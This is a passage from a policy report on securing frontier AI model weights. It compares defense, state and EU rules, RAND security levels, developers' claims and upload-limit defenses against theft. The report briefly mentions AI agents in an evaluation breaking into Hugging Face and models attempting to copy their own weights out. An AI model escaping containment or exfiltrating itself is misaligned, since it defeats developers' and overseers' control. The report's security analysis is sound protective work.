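It is less clear whether the developer would also have to protect the copies of the weights that serve the public or that its researchers use. The framework is meant to reduce risks "to the Department of Defense from the use of such technologies", and its requirements must be "narrowly tailored" where practicable. A company could argue that a thief who copies the weights from its public servers does not interrupt the military's service.

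On the other hand, the definition includes training data and development methods, which a developer would normally keep on its own systems. The weights are also the same in every copy, so someone who stole the public copy could search it for inputs that make the military's version fail. The department takes on that risk by using the model. This broader reading fits the definition better, but officials worried about cost could write a clause that covers only the copies serving the department.

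Even the broader reading leaves out models that the department has not acquired. A developer's newest model may exist for months before anyone can buy it, and a spy might want those weights most. The reading also leaves out companies that have no agreement with the department. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the department agreed with eight companies in May 2026 to deploy their AI on classified networks but excluded Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Section 1513 would not apply to Anthropic's weights unless some part of the department still has an agreement with the company.

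A developer might also sell its model through a cloud provider. The provider would have the defense contract, and the developer might have no agreement with the department. Unlike the CUI clause, Section 1513 does not expressly require contractors to pass their duties on to subcontractors, though the department could add that requirement to the new clause.

### Progress by December 2026

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract clause. It required only a status update to the congressional defense committees within 180 days, or by June 16, 2026. The department does not appear to have published the update, the framework or a proposed clause, although it could have sent the update to the committees privately.

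Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC also began as a provision in a defense authorization act, the one for fiscal 2020, and did not take effect until late 2025. At the same pace, the AI rules would take effect around the end of 2031.

The department's priorities could slow work on the security requirements further. Section 1513 requires the Secretary to weigh the security benefits of any requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this with a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They expect that Congress may have to press the department to take the security benefits seriously.

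Since July the department has also been reviewing CMMC, the program that Congress told it to extend. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies: "compliance doesn't equal security". She favors continuous checks, which would suit model weights well because a thief can copy weights in far less than the three years between CMMC assessments. But if the department added AI requirements to the current CMMC program, most companies would assess their own compliance.

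Two other sections of the same act deal with AI security. Section 1512 requires a policy for AI used within the department that covers risks such as jailbreaks and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The section also requires a review of the department's practices, due to Congress by August 31, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

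Section 6601 is more relevant to commercial developers. It orders the director of the NSA to write guidance on defending American AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the agency will share the guidance with private companies in classified and unclassified versions. Companies can benefit from it without a defense contract, and following it is voluntary.

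### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2025 export control. The main duties in *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe in it the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.

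The law requires the company to follow those practices but does not specify what they should be. If a developer announces that two people must approve every copy of the weights and then lets one engineer make copies alone, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that never promised two-person approval would not break the law by letting one engineer make copies alone, so companies have some reason to promise little.

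Developers can also lower their standards later without anyone's permission. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact details to protect its security, which is sensible but makes its promises harder for outsiders to judge.

SB 53 is weaker still on reporting thefts, because theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for weapons research, the developer might never have to tell the state. The reporting duties for cleared contractors and holders of CUI do not depend on whether anyone is hurt.

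The law's whistleblower provisions may help here. They bar a developer from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees have reasonable cause to believe the company is violating the law and tell the attorney general or a federal authority. Ignoring its own published security practices would be such a violation. As far as the trial reports show, the engineers who took NOFORN papers home from Power Paragon had no comparable channel for reporting a gap between policy and practice.

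New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027, after the governor signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's wording on weights almost exactly but requires companies to describe their practices "in detail". Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but New York kept California's condition of death or bodily injury. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

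New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Unlike the NISPOM's ownership rules, this provision only requires disclosure.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a level of protection. Under the Act, companies must provide adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. American developers must comply if they offer such a model in the EU. They can show compliance by following a code of practice or by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined.

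Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), each company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders such as Ding, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects given what the model can do. The code does not expressly require protection against foreign intelligence services, but a frontier developer would struggle to justify not expecting them.

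The company must then adopt measures that meet the goal. The code lists measures in an appendix and lets companies substitute others that achieve the same objectives. These objectives include preventing unauthorized network access, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insider threats, according to a summary by the Dutch organization ALLAI (2025).

Before putting a model on the market, the company must report its security goal and measures to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It must explain how the measures meet the goal and include any available outside security reviews. The European Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers,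 the maximum fine is far higher than the penalties in California or New York.

The code exempts a model if anyone can download a more capable one, much as the 2025 export control did. For other models, the security commitments last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

### Bills before Congress

The bills in Congress that deal most directly with weights would mainly require reporting. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would apply to companies with Defense Department AI deals worth at least $100 million. The department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers in 2025, so the threshold seems designed to include companies with contracts of that size.

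Vincent explains that these companies would have to tell the department who has access to their weights, what security measures they use and whether anyone has gained unauthorized access. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and other serious vulnerabilities within seven days. The bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so a company could disclose weak protection without having to improve it. Still, officials who learned that thousands of people could copy a model's weights would be well placed to demand changes before renewing the contract.

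Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill on military AI in June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) counts the theft of weights as a "covered incident", without California's requirement that someone be hurt. It also counts credible evidence of attempted theft and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out. A House subcommittee's draft of the next defense authorization act contains a section titled "Department of Defense AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program", according to the House Armed Services Committee.

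The FRONTIER Act would regulate developers whether or not they sell to the military. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add language on containment, which means keeping a model from acting outside the systems its developer has set up for it. He made the proposal after OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Containment overlaps with protecting weights, because a limit on outgoing data can stop both a spy and a model that tries to copy itself.

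Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that, as of early December, the revised FRONTIER Act set no binding federal safety standards. It also describes the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Approval before release would do little for weight security by itself, since a thief can steal the weights while the model is still in training. Evaluators inside the company could at least notice poor security before release.

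### RAND's five security levels

A law that required "adequate" protection for weights would need a way to measure that protection. The most widely used scale is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), from the research organization RAND. It defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer's defenses could probably stop. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* cites this work as guidance that companies can compare themselves with.

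| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
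| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Ding was an insider who worked mostly alone, so a company at level 3 should have had a good chance of stopping him. Officials blamed the 2018 Navy breach on China's Ministry of State Security, which belongs at level 4 or 5. The contractor may still have been able to prevent that theft with security below level 4, because even a very capable agency will use a simple method if it works.

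The scale is useful because a company can follow every item on a checklist and still lose its weights to a strong enough attacker. Its drawback is that nobody can safely test whether a company would withstand a billion-dollar operation by a foreign state, whereas an assessor can check NIST's requirement to limit access to authorized users. Assessors have to rely instead on the measures RAND associates with each level and on attacks by hired testers, who have much smaller budgets.

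Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, hardening the software through which people use them, and running insider-threat programs. They thought level 5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The NSA's guidance under Section 6601 and the vetting help in NSPM-11 are steps toward providing that help. But staff would need clearances to read the classified version of the guidance, which would limit how many engineers could use it.

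### What developers say about their own security

Developers rarely announce which RAND level they meet. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted the ASL-3 security standard, meant to protect the weights from most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups. The company reported using more than 100 security controls. It required two people to authorize access to the weights and limited outgoing data so that copying such a large file would be slow.

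Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 standard to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. The defense cases involve roughly these attackers: an engineer with legitimate access who works for a foreign government, or a foreign intelligence service that has chosen its target. The standard seems close to RAND's level 3, but without protection from the most dangerous insiders.

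xAI made a similar claim in August 2025, writing in its risk management framework that its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker who did not work for a state. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models with "High" capabilities but doesn't translate this into a RAND level.

Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in its February 2025 framework. It recommended about level 2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations were for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind did not claim to meet them yet. It noted that much of the benefit would be lost if other developers did not adopt similar protection. A company gains less from level 4 security if a spy can steal a comparable model from a competitor at level 2.

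In a February 2026 revision of its safety policy, Anthropic cited RAND's finding on level 5 and gave that level as an example of a safeguard that one company may be unable to achieve alone. This is a reasonable argument for government help. It also means that at least one leading developer did not expect that it could stop a major state's top-priority operation without help.

Outsiders have little evidence for checking these statements. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' practices with the measures in the code, but it relies on documents the companies published, which are better evidence of what a company has promised than of how well its security works. Several developers also hold commercial security certifications such as SOC 2, but the outside audits for these examine a company's general controls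 and do not test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. No leading developer appears to have published an independent assessment of its RAND level.

Some secrecy about security measures is justified, because a detailed public audit could help an attacker. The defense system avoids this problem by letting government reviewers see information that is withheld from the public. In the EU, the AI Office can receive confidential reports on a developer's security, but American developers have no equivalent duty to report to a federal agency.

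### Weights compared with defense information

The last column of the table applies to a large American developer whose weights are neither classified nor CUI. It leaves out Section 1513, because the department has not yet put it into a contract clause, and trade-secret law, which requires no safeguards.

| | NISPOM, for classified information | NIST SP 800-171, for CUI | Privately held weights, December 2026 |
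|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel vetting | The government decides who is eligible, and non-citizens get limited access at most | The company screens people before giving them access | The company decides in the United States; the EU code calls for protection against insiders |
| Storage and access | Approved safes, vaults and computer systems; need to know | Authorized users only, least privilege and controlled storage media | The company follows the practices it publishes under SB 53; under the EU code it must meet its own Security Goal |
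| Monitoring | An insider-threat program under a senior official, and reports to the FBI on possible espionage | Logs that trace actions to individual users, which the company reviews | No specific American requirement; SB 53 requires a report of theft only if it causes death or injury |
| Outside inspection | Recurring government reviews, sometimes unannounced | Mostly self-assessment since July 2026, with some government assessments | No routine American inspection; the EU's AI Office receives reports and can request more information |
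| Penalties | Loss of the clearance and classified work, and possible prosecution | Loss of contracts, and up to triple damages for false claims | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million in New York for repeat violations from 2027; larger fines in the EU |

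## How model weights differ from the documents that were taken

Model weights are in some ways easier to guard than Chung's 300,000 pages. Boeing had to keep track of papers in offices, desk drawers and a shared database. A model's weights sit in one very large file, or several that belong together, and the developer can decide which servers hold them. An engineer at Boeing couldn't use a drawing without seeing it, but a developer can let people use a model without letting them read the file, because most of them only need to send it questions. The size of the weights also makes them easier to guard.

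### Size and transfer time

The size of a model's weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one. A hypothetical model with two trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up four trillion bytes, or 4 terabytes (TB). Dividing the size by the rate at which data may leave the servers gives the shortest time in which anyone could copy the file over the network. For this model, that is four days at 1 TB a day, or 40 days at 100 gigabytes (GB) a day.

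Both rates come from *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026). They use 100 GB a day as an example limit on outgoing data and roughly estimate that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day. The table also applies both rates to the earlier thefts, assuming 100 kilobytes per page.

| What someone copies | Size | At 100 GB a day | At 1 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
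| Ding's 14,000 pages | 1.4 GB | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Chung's 300,000 pages, if scanned | 30 GB | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| The Navy contractor's files | 614 GB | 6 days | 15 hours |
| Weights with two trillion parameters | 4 TB | 40 days | 4 days |

A limit of 100 GB a day on network transfers would have been useless against Ding, and it might have slowed the Navy contractor's hackers by a few days. It could not have affected the paper documents Chung carried home, which never crossed a network. A thief also needs nearly all of a model's weights, because a model with large parts missing generally won't work, whereas each of Chung's documents was useful by itself.

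Another advantage of limiting outgoing data is that nobody has to recognize what is leaving. Converting files to PDFs, as Ding did, would not help a thief, because a device that only counts bytes would detect several terabytes in any format.

When Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025, it described them as preliminary. It hoped eventually to set them so low that copying the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of its network. As a side benefit, the work required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

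### How low the limit can go

A company can't set the limit on outbound data below what its customers need to receive. If one data center sends out 1 TB of answers a day, its limit has to be at least 1 TB a day, and an intruder who could use all of that capacity would need four days to copy the weights. If ten data centers share the work equally, each can have a limit of 100 GB a day.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, proposed compressing a model's answers before they leave the data center. The company would keep its best model in an inner data center and run a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, both there and in an outer data center. Because the weaker model can predict much of the better one's output, the inner data center would only have to send the information that the weaker model could not predict, and the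 outer one would reconstruct the full answer for the customer.

Greenblatt thought this might make text 100 times smaller, though he was very unsure of the figure. A company that sends out 1 TB of text a day sends 365 TB a year, about 91 times the size of the 4 TB model. With hundredfold compression it would send only 3.65 TB, so even a thief who controlled every outgoing byte could not copy the whole model within a year. In practice the thief would control much less, because most of the traffic would be real answers, and customers would notice tampering with many of them. The calculation covers only text, and a service that also produces images or video would need a higher limit.

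Greenblatt, who noted that he is not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that restricting uploads would cheaply force thieves to get past the data center's physical security, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defense.

Physical security would then matter more, and the size of the weights would not make them hard to carry out. A drive that holds 4 TB fits in a pocket, while 300,000 sheets of paper weigh more than a ton. Greenblatt's design includes a data center with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch one another. Chung got his papers out of Boeing even though the company also reserved the right to search employees' belongings.

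### Where weights are harder to protect

Boeing could have kept its shuttle specifications off the internet without losing customers, but an AI company has to keep its weights loaded on machines that handle requests from the internet. If each chip can hold 200 GB, one copy of the 4 TB model needs 20 chips, and a popular service runs many copies. RAND noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a commercial model is hard to isolate because it has to stay online.

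Many of these machines belong to cloud providers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and on that basis accuses Anthropic of breaking its own safety policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, posted a note in response. The general argument about hosts is hard to dispute, whether or not the accusation is fair.

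A complete copy of the weights is also useful right away. According to RAND, a thief would also need only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. A country that obtained all of Chung's shuttle specifications would still have needed factories, materials and years of testing before it could fly anything. His Delta IV papers also described an expensive system without including the hardware. Model weights are the finished product of the developer's spending, which was a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 alone.

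A company also can't switch off its model weights once they are stolen. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors had access to the models for several weeks, but nobody had taken the weights, so Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If someone had copied the weights, revoking the key would not have stopped that person from using the copy. Meta could not retrieve LLaMA's weights after they leaked in 2023.

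Nobody can recall copied documents or copied model weights, but only the weights have safeguards that a thief can remove. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban users or withdraw it. A developer would have the same problem with a stolen copy.

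### Algorithmic insights

A developer also has secrets that are more like Boeing's papers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a newer RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. An insight might be a better way to clean training data, a change to a model's architecture, or a method that lets the same chips serve more customers.

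The study concludes that insights are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A company can forbid anyone to keep weights on a laptop, but its researchers can hardly develop a training method without writing about it, discussing it and remembering it. Limits on outgoing data don't help much, since some of the most valuable insights, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, take only a few sentences to explain and could be overheard on a phone call.

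Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, and those at the workshop consistently ranked human sources as the most serious threat. Human sources include bribed employees, planted job candidates, and staff who say too much at a party or in a conference talk. AI researchers give talks and change employers, so developers can face disputes like the one between Mak and Power Paragon over his conference papers.

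Insights, such as training methods, resemble Chung's binders more than weights do. They are spread over many places, many employees need them for ordinary work, and a thief can benefit from taking just one. People can also carry them out in memory, like the knowledge of the shuttle that Chung used in his lectures. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with chips, data and skilled engineers, much as the shuttle papers were useful only to a country with an aerospace industry.

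Ding's files fit this pattern too, although many of them described chips and machines, which the study does not count as algorithmic insights.

Most of Chung's papers concerned particular aircraft and spacecraft, while an insight can improve every model that the thief trains afterward. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that learned the method before its publication could have made each of its later models more useful, though it would not have gained a model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power as its competitors for the same performance.

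The strongest protections in the RAND study closely resemble those in the NISPOM. The study uses five levels for insights, as it does for weights. At level 3, a company labels documents by sensitivity and divides its research into compartments, each with a list of people allowed access. Level 5 adds cleared staff, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The experts largely agreed on the basic measures but disagreed about whether the strictest ones were worth the damage to research. Some specialists in traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproofing and electronic shielding, while most experts from the intelligence community considered them essential against foreign states.

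A competitor can also imitate a model through distillation, by training its own model on answers the developer sells, without stealing anything from the developer's servers. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent this, because the developer sends those answers out as part of its service. A million answers of 2 KB each come to 2 GB, or 1/2,000 the size of the 4 TB model. The developer has to look for suspicious accounts instead.

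### How quickly weights lose value

Chung collected papers for decades, and many of them stayed relevant because aircraft remain in service for so long. His collection included papers on the B-52 bomber and the Chinook helicopter, which are both still flying. Model weights lose their value much faster, because there is little reason to steal a model once anyone can download an equally good one.

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. It was longer for some other releases, including 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI,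 a research group, used a different index in May and found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

The gap in hacking ability, which worries officials most, seems to be somewhat longer. In July AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found six to seven months in October. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the private tests may be more reliable.

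All of these figures compare publicly available models, and a spy may be more interested in unreleased ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. The newest weights therefore probably stay valuable for longer than the public comparisons suggest, though for much less time than a bomber stays in service.

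Limits on outgoing data are more useful because model weights lose their value quickly. If the lead over open models is four months, a thief who needs 40 days to copy the weights using all the permitted traffic loses a third of that lead. A thief who can use only a tenth of the traffic needs 400 days, and by then anyone could probably download a better model.

However, a model can still do harm after others catch up with it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. During those months, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service stole the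 weights on the day the developer finished training, defenders would lose that time, possibly without knowing it.

A short lead also weakens a developer's own reason to pay for security. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a composite test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A company in OpenAI's position might reasonably decide that its weights would soon be worth little to a competitor and limit its security spending. That calculation does not include the harm a thief could do to other people in the meantime.

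Insights vary more in how long they give an advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some do so for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else finds the same idea or a better one. A method that still works for the next generation of models can stay valuable longer than the weights it helped to produce, so a company that guards only its weights may leave that method exposed.
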